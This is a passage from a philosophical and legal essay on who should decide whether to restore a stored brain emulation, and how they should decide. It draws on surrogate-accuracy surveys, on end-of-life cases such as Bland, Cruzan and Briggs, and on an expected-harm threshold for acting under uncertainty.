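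The Swiss results show the same thing on one question. Almost 95% of participants would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity and were unlikely to regain it. Assuming that a partner agreed with the majority would have been right about 95% of the time, but only 81% of participants predicted their partner's answer correctly, partly because some said they didn't know.

Taken literally, the American rule would mean restoring Ines, because a successful restoration would leave her able to reason, remember and communicate. But the people who gave the answers it is based on were thinking of comas, resuscitation and returning to their own lives. A prior for restoration needs to be based on evidence about restoration itself or something close to it.

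Iwasaki (2024), in *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, surveyed 222 American adults about Catherine, an imaginary woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and images. When nobody knew what Catherine would have wanted, 11% of respondents found this socially acceptable. When her parents agreed to it, 27% did. Iwasaki then told a random half of the respondents that Catherine had consented while alive, and 58% of them found it acceptable. The other half heard that she had refused, and 3% of them found it acceptable.

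If they were in Catherine's place, 28% of respondents would agree to being recreated, 59% would not, and the rest were neutral. Only 17% would agree to recreating Catherine if she were their daughter. Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should forbid recreating the dead unless they consented.

The experiment is good evidence that people care what the dead person wanted and do not accept her parents' agreement in place of hers, but it is weak evidence of how many people would want restoration. Catherine's android would imitate her from what she left behind. It would comfort her friends, but it would not extend Catherine's life. Someone could refuse such an android because she dislikes a company putting words in her mouth, and still want to wake up herself. Someone else might be happy to leave her family a chatbot but not want to live again. The 28% could therefore be too low or too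 high as a prior for Ines.

Surveys on uploading ask a closer question. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 people a website about two fictional uploaded characters, then asked whether they would upload their own minds if their bodies were dying. Thirty-eight percent said they would. In the team's 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would and almost twice as many said they would not. Many were unsure in both surveys. The samples are small, and the 128 people had just spent about an hour with clips from a television comedy and a video game, which may have influenced their answers.

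People's hopes, worries and conditions may be more useful to a surrogate than the percentages. Thornton and colleagues' participants chose being there for loved ones after death as the most attractive feature of uploading, and mental abuse or torture as the most worrying. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. When offered a fixed extension of life or immortality, 41% preferred the extension and about a quarter wanted neither.

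Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, asked almost 1,500 people about having their bodies preserved for possible revival. Twenty percent had not signed up but were interested, and 6% intended to do it, though most of that 6% had taken no formal step. Some of the reluctance was about money, and a surrogate can't infer from that whether a person would want to wake if somebody else paid. Forty-five percent worried that their loved ones would not be there when they revived, and 44% would be significantly more likely to sign up if they could specify the conditions for revival. The researchers work for a foundation that promotes preservation and recruited through classified advertisements that mentioned "brain freezing", so their respondents may have been unusually curious.

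Enthusiasts give very different answers. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years from now, after an upload that destroyed the brain, as about themselves today. By contrast, Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?*, citing Fortune, reports that 19% of lower-income Americans would want a technology company to download their minds.

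A starting estimate of 20% to 40% would fit most of these surveys of the general public, but their questions differ so much that the range is only a rough guess. It also counts only the people who said yes, and Ines may have been among the many who were unsure. The estimate should depend on what kind of person she was. According to Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain*, the psychologist Michael Laakasuo's team found more approval of uploading among people with more exposure to science fiction, and more disapproval among the traditionally religious.

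Ines also had her brain scanned, which most people in these surveys never did. With a prior of 25%, a scan that was free and routine (the earlier ratio of 1.5) raises the probability to 33%, and the daughter's yes raises it to about 52%. If scanning was expensive and unpleasant (the ratio of 18), the scan alone raises it to 86%, and the daughter's yes raises it to 93%. The scan can therefore be much stronger evidence than the daughter's belief. The surrogate also has to ask why the daughter believes it. If her only reason is that Ines had the scan, the surrogate has already counted that evidence.

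### Why relatives may do worse with restoration

The 68% accuracy figure comes from questions about familiar treatments, asked of people who usually still saw each other. Those people were probably right partly because they knew what most people want, which Ines's relatives don't know in her case. A surrogate who starts from a survey and then credits a relative with the full 68% may be counting public opinion twice.

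Thirty years have also passed, and the daughter now knows a world in which restoration is possible and perhaps ordinary, while Ines knew it only as an idea. If the daughter projects her own views, she will attribute to her mother the opinions of someone used to that world. Ines's choice would also depend on where she would live, who would be with her and who would control the hardware. The Swiss couples were less accurate about where to die and whether to die alone than about life-prolonging treatment, which suggests that relatives find the answers to such personal questions harder to predict.

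Some people will be easier to predict than the average patient. A woman who argued about uploading at dinner for twenty years has given her family more evidence of her views than most patients give theirs about ventilators. For someone who rarely mentioned it, an accuracy of 68% is probably too high an estimate. If the daughter is right only 55% of the time, her yes raises the probability that Ines would choose restoration from 25% to 29%. A surrogate would then learn more by asking her what Ines said and did, and when, than by asking what Ines would have chosen.

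## What is in a stored mind's best interests?

If Ines's messages and her relatives' memories don't show what she would have chosen, her surrogate has to ask what would be best for her. People use "best for her" to mean two different things.

Some people use "best interests" to mean the stored person's welfare, measured by standards that would apply to anybody. The surrogate asks how long she would live if restored, how much pleasure and pain she would feel, and whether she could think clearly and spend time with other people. Her opinions matter only if they affect how her life would go. The pure-objective test in *Conroy* was close to this.

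The test in English law is broader. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who decides for a person lacking capacity must consider all the relevant circumstances, including her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision, and anything else she would probably have considered. Where practicable, the decision-maker must also consult the people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare. The Act contains no formula for weighing these factors.

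The broader version lets Ines's surrogate give some weight to evidence that is too thin for substituted judgment. Suppose her messages show only that she hated depending on other people. Her surrogate couldn't infer from this whether she would have chosen restoration, but it is a reason to think that a life in which a company controls her every waking hour would be bad for her in particular.

Parliament wrote the Act for living patients, and parts of it don't fit a backup well. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity because of an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions, but a stored file isn't functioning at all. Section 4 also requires the decision-maker to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. If a patient will probably wake next week, that is often a reason to wait and let her decide. Ines will regain capacity only if somebody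 else decides to restore her, so waiting won't let her make that decision herself.

### Bland, James and Briggs

In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football ground cut off oxygen to 17-year-old Anthony Bland's brain and left him in a persistent vegetative state. He could breathe on his own but was aware of nothing, and the doctors who examined him agreed that he would never improve. He had never said what he would want in that condition. With his parents' support, the hospital asked the courts whether his doctors could lawfully stop feeding him through a tube. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords ruled that they could.

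Lord Goff held that substituted judgment was no part of English law. He asked whether it was in Bland's best interests for treatment to prolong his life, and found nothing to weigh, because treatment is useless if the patient is unconscious and cannot improve. Lord Mustill went further, saying that Bland had "no best interests of any kind" because he felt no pain and knew nothing of his family's distress. His doctors' duty to feed him had ended because he no longer had an interest in being kept alive.

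A backup may have interests even though, like Bland, it is aware of nothing. Mustill held that Bland had an interest in being kept alive when he first came into the doctors' care. He was already unaware then, but he might still have recovered. He lost the interest when all hope of recovery had gone. A backup from which Ines could wake is closer to Bland at that early stage. The ruling is also little help to anyone who wants to delete her. Mustill treated stopping the feeding as an omission, whereas erasing a file is an act, and he said that a doctor who actively kills a patient commits murder, even out of kindness.

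David James, a professional musician, went into hospital in May 2012, aged about 68, with a problem that doctors soon solved. He then caught an infection. By December he had had a stroke and a cardiac arrest, and he depended on a ventilator. His doctors classed him as minimally conscious, but he kissed his wife, smiled over a newspaper and seemed to enjoy the videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked a court to let it withhold three treatments if he got worse: drugs for dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and resuscitation if his heart stopped. His family objected. The first judge refused the hospital's request. The Court of Appeal granted it after James's condition became much worse, and he died ten days after the ruling.

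In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), Lady Hale held that recovery meant resuming "a quality of life which Mr James would regard as worthwhile". Decision-makers had to consider his social and psychological welfare as well as his medical condition, so his close family life carried great weight. His wishes also mattered but were not decisive. Hale held that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result on the new medical evidence, but that two of its judges had wrongly asked whether treatment could return James to good health, and the third had wrongly asked what a reasonable patient would want.

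Hale would probably have ruled out resuscitation even on the earlier evidence, partly because it might have revived James with worse disabilities than before. A faulty restoration could do the same to Ines. Hale also insisted that courts ask whether giving a treatment is in the patient's interests, rather than whether withholding it is. Doctors need a justification for treating someone who cannot consent, and they may not give a treatment that would not be in the patient's interests. By this reasoning, Ines's surrogate has to justify restoring her but does not have to show that storage is good for her. English judges also start from a strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's interests, and this is usually the main argument for treatment. It would support restoring Ines only if restoration would continue her life rather than start somebody else's.

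Paul Briggs, a police officer and Gulf War veteran, suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 2015. His wife asked the Court of Protection to end his tube feeding, while his doctors wanted to move him to a rehabilitation unit. In *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (2016), Mr Justice Charles assumed that Briggs would make the best realistic recovery. He would then be happy and able to choose between a red T-shirt and a blue one, but he would need care around the clock, be unable to make complex decisions, and have no insight into his former life.

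Charles accepted that this life would have value, and Briggs's future feelings alone would have given him good reason to continue the feeding. But Briggs's family and a police colleague convinced him that Briggs would have found such a life intolerable, because he could no longer take a meaningful part in anything he and his family had enjoyed together. Charles therefore refused consent to further feeding. He held that if a court can establish with enough certainty what the patient would have decided about something so personal, that decision should generally prevail over the presumption in favour of life. In other kinds of cases it may not prevail. For example, if a man has made a series of ruinous investments, a court can refuse to make another for him, even if he would have made it himself.

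One could object that Briggs would have been content in the rehabilitation unit, and that the court protected him from a life he would have enjoyed. One of the doctors testified that the brain damage had made him a different person, so it is less clear why the earlier man's horror should settle the question. I think this objection applies only partly to Ines.

If restoration works, Ines will wake with her own values and can say what she thinks of her new life. The objection still applies if restoration produces a cheerful woman who has forgotten her marriage and cares about nothing that Ines cared about.

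### Can restoration benefit someone who is not running?

Bland, James and Briggs were all alive when the judges first considered their interests. Ines is a file, and it is not obvious that a file can gain or lose anything.

One view is that Ines loses a good life by staying in storage. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in his 1970 essay "Death" that death is bad for a person because it deprives her of good things, even though she is not there to mind. If Ines would have thirty good years after restoration, leaving her in storage for ever deprives her of them. This fits how most people think about an early death, and Mustill's view that Bland had something to lose while he might still recover.

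It is a weaker argument for restoring her soon. If she will have thirty good years whether she wakes now or in a decade, she loses only what disappears in the meantime. For Ines that is mainly her daughter, who is now about 60. Each year of delay leaves them one year less that they could spend together. After the daughter's death, the same argument would still favour restoring Ines at some point, but the surrogate would have much less reason to hurry.

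Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because it has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. Someone could similarly argue that a backup has no present interests, because it feels and wants nothing, so there is nobody who could be worse off.

People who hold this view have to explain why a patient under general anaesthetic still has interests, since he feels nothing either. They can reply that his living brain still holds his desires and attachments, while the file only describes a brain. The reply is reasonable, but it becomes less convincing the more complete the file is. If the file holds everything about Ines that her sleeping brain would hold, the remaining difference is that the brain is alive, and it is hard to say why that should decide whether she has anything to lose.

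Even if the file has no interests, the surrogate cannot ignore Ines's welfare. Once she is running, she will have interests like anyone else's, and if her life is miserable, she will have a complaint against whoever restored her.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the strength of a person's interest in her future depends on how good that future would be and how closely her present mind is connected to her future mind, through such things as memory, intention and character. He calls this a time-relative interest. This idea helps explain why death seems worse for a woman of 20 than for a newborn baby, who loses more years but has hardly any psychological connection to the adult it would become.

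Some invented numbers illustrate this for Ines. Suppose the life after restoration is worth 100, and a complete connection counts as 1. The woman who wakes would remember and want almost exactly what the file records, so the connection might be 0.95 and the interest 95. Ines at 60, shortly before her death, was less closely connected to that woman, who would know nothing of Ines's last two years. Her interest in the restored life might have been 80. If the file had decayed until most of her memories and character were gone, the connection might be 0.3 and the interest only 30, however happy the woman who woke was. The thirty years in storage do not weaken the connection, because Ines's mind has not changed during them.

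McMahan's account measures the interest of somebody who already exists, so it cannot show that the file is somebody. He also holds that a person survives only if enough of her brain continues to exist and function. If he is right, the emulation is not Ines and its good life is not hers. A surrogate who uses his idea that interests come in degrees therefore has to set aside his view of survival.

On this account, some retired AI systems may have only a weak interest in running again, even if they have minds and their developers have exact records of them. If a model starts each conversation with no memory of the last, little carries over between conversations except its general knowledge and character.

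These views differ on whether a good life is a reason to restore Ines for her own sake. None of them allows a surrogate to restore her to a terrible life, because whoever wakes will have to live it. The risk of a terrible life is therefore a firmer basis for a decision than the prospect of a good one.

### What Ines could gain and what could go wrong

If restoration works, Ines has far better prospects than James or Briggs had. She could think, talk, make her own decisions and perhaps live for decades. She would see her daughter again, though her daughter would now be slightly older than her, and she could get to know her grandchildren as adults. She could resume a project like writing a history of her town, but it would be too late for one like training a successor at work.

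She would also hear about thirty years of losses in a few days. Her husband has remarried, many of her friends have probably died, and the people who love her finished grieving for her years ago. Unlike them, she would have had no time to get used to all this. Life might also feel strange in more basic ways, because she would have a virtual body, a robotic one, or none.

A custodian might offer to spare her the shock by running her in a copy of her old house, with a simulated husband who had never remarried. Kent grants that an emulated life in isolation might be miserable, and imagines a similar simulation in which the person seems to meet many other people. He acknowledges the objection that a life lived under such a deception has no value. If the surrogate counts only how Ines would feel, the simulated house looks attractive. Under the English approach, the surrogate would also have to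 ask whether she would want a happy marriage to a program she mistook for her husband. Most people would probably be appalled, but a few might not be, and her messages may show how much she cared about knowing the truth.

Ines's memory could be wrong in ways nobody notices at first. If the scan missed part of what she knew about her daughter, she might fill the gap with a plausible story and believe it. Or she might notice that something was missing but be unable to find out what. Her relatives could correct some of this, but then she would be learning about her own life from people who want different things from her.

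A custodian could also exploit her in ways that no hospital could exploit a patient. It could run many copies of her and hire them out, reset each one to the morning of its first day whenever the copy grew tired or resentful, or edit her so that she never objected. Kent suggests that engineers might be able to optimise an emulation to run significantly faster than it did at first. If Ines ever ran a thousand times faster than a living brain, and a fault left her alone and frightened for eight hours, it would seem to her like about eleven months.

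A patient's illness happens to one person and eventually ends, but a stored mind could be copied, which makes the possible harm larger still. Kent asks whether running an identical life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or only about as much. The same question applies to suffering if every run is exactly alike. But copies of Ines who work for different customers would have different experiences, so if a hundred of them suffered for a year, that would be a hundred years of suffering.

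All of this assumes that an emulation can suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, a survey of the ethical problems the technology raises, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real mouse's tail. The example is about the person's impulse and does not show that the emulated mouse feels pain. Judging by analogy is still a sensible rule for Ines's surrogate. If she screams, mistakenly treating the scream as real would do very little harm, while ignoring real pain could be monstrous.

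### What the surrogate has to find out

Only some of these dangers should rule out restoration. Briggs would never have regained the capacity to judge his own life, but Ines would regain hers. Her surrogate can therefore leave her to deal with problems that she could solve, put up with, or refuse to live with. Restoration is against her interests if it exposes her to something serious that she could do nothing about once awake.

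The surrogate should first find out how good the backup is. Losing a few years of memories or a language would be sad, but Ines could cope, as many people do after a stroke. The surrogate should refuse restoration if the damage would probably leave her in constant distress or confusion, unable to explain what was wrong. If it would leave her contented but greatly changed, the answer depends on what she valued, as it did for Briggs. The best evidence would come from earlier restorations of people whose brains were scanned the same way. Animals may also provide some evidence, since scientists will probably emulate their brains before human ones, according to Live Science. That evidence would be limited to visible signs such as distress, because an animal can't report that its memories are wrong.

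Her legal position matters at least as much. If the law treats a running emulation as the custodian's property, Ines could not leave, refuse work, own anything or go to court. That should rule out restoring her, even if the present custodian is kind, because the custodian could sell her or go bankrupt, and the next owner might be cruel. A happy life under a kind owner might be better than no life, but Ines would have no means of keeping it happy, and she loses little by waiting for better laws if her file is safe. Whether the law gives back her old name, her marriage or her house matters much less, because a person can build a life without them if she has the ordinary rights of an adult.

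Money affects Ines more directly than it affects most people, because she needs hardware and electricity to think. But if she ran out of money and the custodian only paused her, she would be back in storage and would feel nothing. A shortage of money is therefore a good reason to delay restoration until somebody sets up a fund, but it is decisive only if running out would lead to deletion or forced work. The surrogate should check the custodian's terms for what happens when a payment fails.

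Someone also has to be there when Ines wakes. Her daughter is willing, and a person who knew Ines could explain what has happened far better than an employee. But the daughter is 60, and Ines may outlive her by decades, so the surrogate should ask who else would be in Ines's life in twenty years. Other restored people might be good company, since they would have lost the same world. Restoration can be in her interests even without family, because plenty of people make friends late in life and among strangers, but not if she would have no real contact with anybody.

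The last thing to establish is whether anyone could stop Ines's custodian, or a thief, from misusing her, such as by running copies without her consent, editing her, or speeding her up while she is in distress. She would need an outside inspector who can see how many copies are running and what is happening to them, and who has the power to intervene. A promise from the custodian is not enough, because she could not check it from inside the custodian's computers.

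Ines must also be able to end her new life. Suppose she tries it for a year, decides against it and asks the custodian to end it. If the custodian keeps the original file, it can start her again the next day, and the new Ines won't remember having asked. Her refusal would protect her only if it also covered every copy of the file, or if it were recorded where any future surrogate would have to look. If nobody can guarantee this, the surrogate should not restore her.

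### Where relatives and society come in

Ines's daughter would be overjoyed to have her back, and her son would lose his inheritance. Each of these is a reason for or against restoration only if Ines would have cared about it.

English law takes other people's interests into account to the extent that the patient's own values would have. Hale noted that a patient might have considered altruistic motives and concern for others. Charles observed that many people, perhaps most, would think about how such a decision would affect their husband, wife or children. Briggs was a devoted father, so it mattered to the case that his five-year-old daughter was frightened of visiting him in hospital. His wife also recalled that he had thought care homes were no place for children to visit relatives.

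Ines presumably loved her children, so her surrogate can give some weight to the daughter's grief and the son's money, but only as much as Ines would have given them. If she spent her last working years helping her son buy a house, she would probably hate to ruin him by waking up, though she might still prefer to wake and let him keep the money. Her husband's embarrassment at having two wives would count for something if she was protective of him, but very little if she would have found it funny.

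The custodian's profits, a historian's wish to interview Ines and an employer's need for her skills do not count in their own right. If they did, enough benefit to other people could outweigh any amount of misery for her. A company could then justify waking her to do work she hated by pointing to a million satisfied customers. The same rule protects her from deletion when her file becomes a nuisance to her family.

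Restoration does place burdens on other people, and somebody has to consider them. In Bland's case, Mustill acknowledged the argument that the staff and money devoted to him might do more good for other patients. He thought the argument had great force but held that only Parliament could weigh such burdens. A government could similarly limit how much electricity goes to emulations, or which restorations public money pays for. Those limits would determine whether anyone offers to restore Ines, just as an English patient can refuse a treatment but cannot make a doctor provide one. If somebody does offer, her surrogate should decide whether to accept based on what restoration would mean for her.

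## How strong must the evidence be, and when should the surrogate wait?

Ines's surrogate may conclude that she probably wanted restoration, and must then decide whether "probably" is enough. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decider may act on it. American civil courts normally require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than false. Before they end a parent's rights over a child or commit someone to a mental hospital, they require clear and convincing evidence. This standard is considerably higher, but courts don't assign it a percentage.

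### Cruzan and Wendland

A car accident in Missouri in January 1983 left Nancy Cruzan's brain without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She remained in a persistent vegetative state, fed through a tube. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, but the staff refused to do so without a court's approval. About a year before the accident, Cruzan had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least "halfway normally". A trial judge thought this was enough evidence to stop the feeding, but Missouri's highest court disagreed because it did not find the evidence clear and convincing.

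In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), five of the nine justices held that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before life support was withdrawn, though they did not impose this standard on other states. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. Nobody can correct a wrongful death, but if a court wrongly keeps a patient alive, a new treatment, new evidence of her wishes or a change in the law may later correct the mistake. Rehnquist also worried that some families would not protect the patient, and that nobody at the hearing might argue the other side.

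Justice Brennan replied in dissent that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable for the patient. If Cruzan would have refused the tube, each year of feeding distorted her family's memory of her and prolonged a condition she would have found degrading, and a later ruling could not undo that. He also objected that Missouri demanded strict proof to stop treatment but none to continue it. Few people could meet such a standard, since the surveys he cited found that only 9% to 23% of Americans had put instructions in writing. He thought courts should appoint someone independent to look for more evidence instead of discounting what they had.

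Brennan called the prospect of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", but new evidence arrived within six months. That autumn the family found friends of Cruzan's who had not appeared at the first hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feeding Tube Is Removed From Right-to-Die Patient*. Stars and Stripes (1990) counted three new witnesses. In December the trial judge found the evidence clear and convincing, and Cruzan died 12 days after his ruling (Los Angeles Times, *Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted*, 1990). Rehnquist was right that someone could still correct the mistake, but the correction did not give back the three years the legal fight had taken, which was Brennan's main point.

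Robert Wendland, a Californian, rolled his truck in 1993 and spent months in a coma. He regained consciousness and learned to catch a ball and pick out a coloured block, but he could not speak. His wife Rose refused to let surgeons replace his feeding tube for a fourth time. Their daughters and his brother agreed that he would not have wanted it. All 20 members of the hospital's ethics committee approved her decision, but they had not spoken to his mother or sister, who then went to court. In one session, Wendland's doctor asked him questions that he could answer by pressing "yes" and "no" buttons. He answered most of them, but gave no answer when the doctor asked whether he wanted to die.

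Werdegar (2001), in *Conservatorship of Wendland*, ruled for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Rose Wendland needed clear and convincing evidence either that her husband would have refused tube feeding or that stopping it was in his best interests. Her evidence met neither test. He had said he did not want to live like a vegetable, but he was not in a vegetative state, and the court wanted remarks that matched his condition more closely. He died before the ruling. Werdegar limited the rule to conscious patients who had left no formal instructions and whose guardians proposed to let them die, and said it did not affect the vast majority of medical decisions. Santa Clara University nevertheless describes disagreement over the rule's scope as one cause of confusion about patients in public guardianship.

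A court that demanded an equally close match from Ines would almost never approve her restoration, because she could hardly have described in advance the world thirty years later or her husband's second marriage.

### Which mistakes could someone correct?

Werdegar's main reason for the high standard was that treatment is reversible and withdrawing it is not. For Ines, the equivalent of treatment is restoration, which is not reversible in the same way. If she woke and was horrified to learn that her husband had remarried, the custodian could pause her and go back to the original file, which would hold no memory of waking. But that would not undo what the woman who woke had experienced.

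Deletion is irreversible too, so storage is the only choice that anyone can correct later, as long as the backup survives. The reasoning that favoured treatment for Cruzan therefore favours storage for Ines. It puts the burden of proof on her daughter, who wants her restored, and on anyone who wants her deleted. For a similar reason, the trial judge in Wendland's case put the burden on the person who proposes to act. He thought it more rational to ask that person "why?" than to ask the opponents "why not?"

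Brennan's reply is still somewhat persuasive. He pointed out that tube feeding was the "status quo" only because the state let hospitals continue it over a family's protests. Storage likewise continues only because somebody pays for it and a company keeps the machines running. If Ines thought one life was enough, keeping her in a data centre for decades may wrong her, even though she, like Cruzan, feels nothing. If she longed to return, a restoration after her daughter's death would come too late for much of what she wanted. Waiting can therefore harm her in either case, but probably less than a mistaken restoration or deletion would.

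### The threshold

The confidence the surrogate needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that Ines would want restoration. Let R be the harm of restoring her if she would not have wanted it, and N the harm of leaving her in storage permanently if she would have wanted restoration.

Restoring her is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. Refusing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × N. Restoring her is better when

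(1 − p) × R < p × N

and adding p × R to both sides, then dividing by R + N, gives

p > R / (R + N).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard of proof. If restoring an unwilling person is three times as bad as leaving a willing one in storage, then R = 3, N = 1 and the threshold is 75%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a rule of the same form for trials, called Kaplan's formula. Under this rule, a court should convict if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one.

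At a 75% threshold, the surrogate would refuse many people who wanted to come back. Suppose 100 people each have a 70% chance of wanting restoration. Restoring them all would wake about 30 against their will, while refusing them all would leave about 70 willing people in storage. Because the formula counts each unwanted restoration as three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it gives a total harm of 90 for restoring and 70 for refusing. It therefore favours refusing all 100, which protects the 30 at the expense of the 70. Brennan likewise objected that strict standards prevent one kind of mistake by causing more of the other.

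In the earlier illustration, the daughter said yes in both cases. The probability was 52% when the scan was free and routine, and 93% when it was expensive and unpleasant. A surrogate who used the 75% threshold would refuse in the first case and restore in the second.

### What waiting is worth

The surrogate can also leave the file alone and keep looking for evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the custodian has a 0.5% chance of losing the backup each year. The chance that it survives for twenty years is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so the chance of losing it is about 9.5%. Suppose also that conclusive evidence of Ines's wishes will turn up at the end of the twenty years. The surrogate will then restore her only if she wanted it, so the only remaining risk is that she wanted to return and the custodian loses the file first. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.095 × 1, or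 about 0.07.

| Probability that she wants restoration | Cost of restoring now | Cost of refusing for good | Cost of waiting for conclusive evidence, before the cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 93% | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

On these figures, restoring her now beats waiting only if the surrogate is more than about 97% sure, even when delay costs nothing.

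If Ines wanted to return, waiting twenty years would make restoration worth less to her, because by then her daughter and more of her friends may be dead and the world will be stranger to her. At 93%, waiting is better than restoring her now only if the delay reduces restoration's value to her by less than about 14%. Losing her daughter would probably reduce it by more, so the surrogate should not wait that long. At 70%, the surrogate would otherwise refuse to restore her, and a late restoration is better than none as long as Ines would still find it worth having.

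If no evidence will come, waiting is no better than refusing. After twenty years the surrogate's estimate is still 70%, the surrogate refuses for the same reason, and the expected loss is still 0.7. Waiting lowers the expected loss to about 0.38 if there is an even chance of conclusive evidence, but only to about 0.64 if the chance is one in ten. These figures again exclude any loss from the delay itself.

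Less conclusive evidence can also help, and it may take less than twenty years to find. Suppose nobody has yet asked an old friend of Ines's whether Ines would want to be restored. Assume the friend is right 68% of the time, like the average surrogate in the hospital studies, and that her errors are independent of the evidence so far. If she said yes, the probability would rise from 70% to 83% and the surrogate would restore Ines; if she said no, it would fall to 52% and the surrogate would refuse. Asking her reduces the expected loss from 0.70 to about 0.51, and might take an afternoon.

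Cruzan's family got their new evidence by looking for it. Ines's surrogate should start looking at the beginning of any wait, because witnesses forget and die. The surrogate should take statements from Ines's friends, ask the scanning clinic for her consent form, and set a date to decide again. Without a date, the wait can go on indefinitely, which has the same effect as refusing to restore her, but nobody has to justify it.

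Waiting can also make restoration less dangerous, even if the surrogate learns nothing new about Ines's wishes. Restoration methods may improve, and the law may give restored people rights they now lack. If these changes reduced R from 3 to 2, the threshold would fall to about 67%, and a probability of 70% would be high enough.

### Who sets R and N?

Nobody can measure R or N. Even for criminal trials, where the possible outcomes are much more familiar, scholars have worked on the problem for over half a century without agreeing. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* describes continuing disputes over how desirable each outcome is and which equations to use.

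A ratio of three to one may well be too cautious. Suppose Ines could end her new life at any time, with a guarantee that nobody would restart her. If she woke unwillingly, she would suffer a serious wrong and some distress before ending it. If she wanted to wake and never did, she might lose thirty good years. Someone who weighs the mistakes this way could set R = 1 and N = 3, which puts the threshold at 25%. But the right to stop would be little use to someone who believed suicide was a sin, and for her R could be very large.

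The numbers also depend on what the backup is. If Ines is a patient, leaving her in storage permanently is close to letting her die, so N is large. But if the backup isn't anyone until it runs, N is only the harm of ignoring a dead woman's wish. As N approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%. Two careful surrogates could therefore agree on all the evidence about Ines and still disagree about restoring her.

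Ines is the best source for both numbers. She may have written that she feared being owned more than being dead, or that she would risk almost anything for another decade. If she left no clue, a legislature could set a default, since Rehnquist described the standard of proof as society's judgment about how to share the risk of error. Her relatives should not choose the ratio after seeing the evidence. If everyone accepts 70%, her son can block restoration by insisting on three to one, and her daughter can secure it by insisting on two to one.

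The formula also assumes that Ines would have given a definite yes or no. If she would have been undecided, p does not describe anything about her, and the surrogate has to decide based on her best interests instead.

### When the archive is failing

If the custodian announces that it will close in six months, the surrogate should first try to move the file. Moving it would allow more time to decide, as the early retrieval did in the Zhu case.

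A second copy kept elsewhere also makes waiting much safer. If each copy has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, the failures are independent, and someone replaces a lost copy before the next year begins, the chance of losing both that year is 0.0025%. However, two copies held by one company may fail together, and every extra copy is another that a thief could run. Even a poor archive may be good enough for a while. At a 2% yearly risk, the chance of loss over twenty years is about 33%. If p = 0.7, waiting for conclusive evidence therefore carries an expected loss of about 0.23, not counting the harm from delay, which is still well below the expected loss from refusing.

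If nobody can move or copy the file, the surrogate has to restore Ines or lose her. At 70%, with R = 3 and N = 1, the surrogate should let her be lost according to the formula, although she probably wanted to live. Many people would find that hard to accept, perhaps because they do not believe that waking someone unwillingly is three times as bad as losing her. If Ines would wake with secure rights, including the right to stop, a ratio closer to one to one seems more reasonable, and 70% would then justify restoring her. If she would wake as somebody's property, the surrogate should refuse even if that means losing her. An independent engineer should confirm that the archive is failing, because a custodian that wants a quick decision could invent a deadline.

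## Which people have authority to decide, and in what order?

Ines's daughter, husband and son could read the same messages and disagree about what they show, so somebody needs the authority to decide. Ines could have appointed an agent, someone who makes medical decisions under a signed power of attorney, but most people never do. *Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) puts the share of Americans with any advance directive at around 20 to 29%. When there is no agent, the law has to supply a default surrogate or leave the decision to a court.

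### How American law picks a surrogate

DeMartino and colleagues read the statutes in force in March 2016 in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 41 of them, somebody could become a default surrogate without a court appointment. Thirty-five of the 41 ranked the candidates, 28 for every medical decision and seven only for decisions about life-sustaining treatment. The other six set no binding order. Of the ten remaining states, six ranked relatives only for special purposes, most often consent to research, and four had no law on the subject.

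Every ranking put the spouse, children and parents at or near the top. Eight states placed an unmarried partner or a "chosen adult" level with the spouse or just below. The lists had little in common after fourth place. Some named only relatives, while others also included doctors, a social worker or a hospital ethics committee. Twenty-three statutes allowed a friend to decide but ranked friends low.

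States also disagreed about who could qualify as a surrogate. Thirty required a surrogate to be able to make complex medical decisions, though none explained how a doctor should test this in someone who isn't the doctor's patient. Some required only that the surrogate be "reasonably available", and others considered how often she had seen the patient before and during the illness. In Ines's case, it would be useful to consider contact before she was stored, but requiring contact during storage would exclude everybody because people don't visit a stored file.

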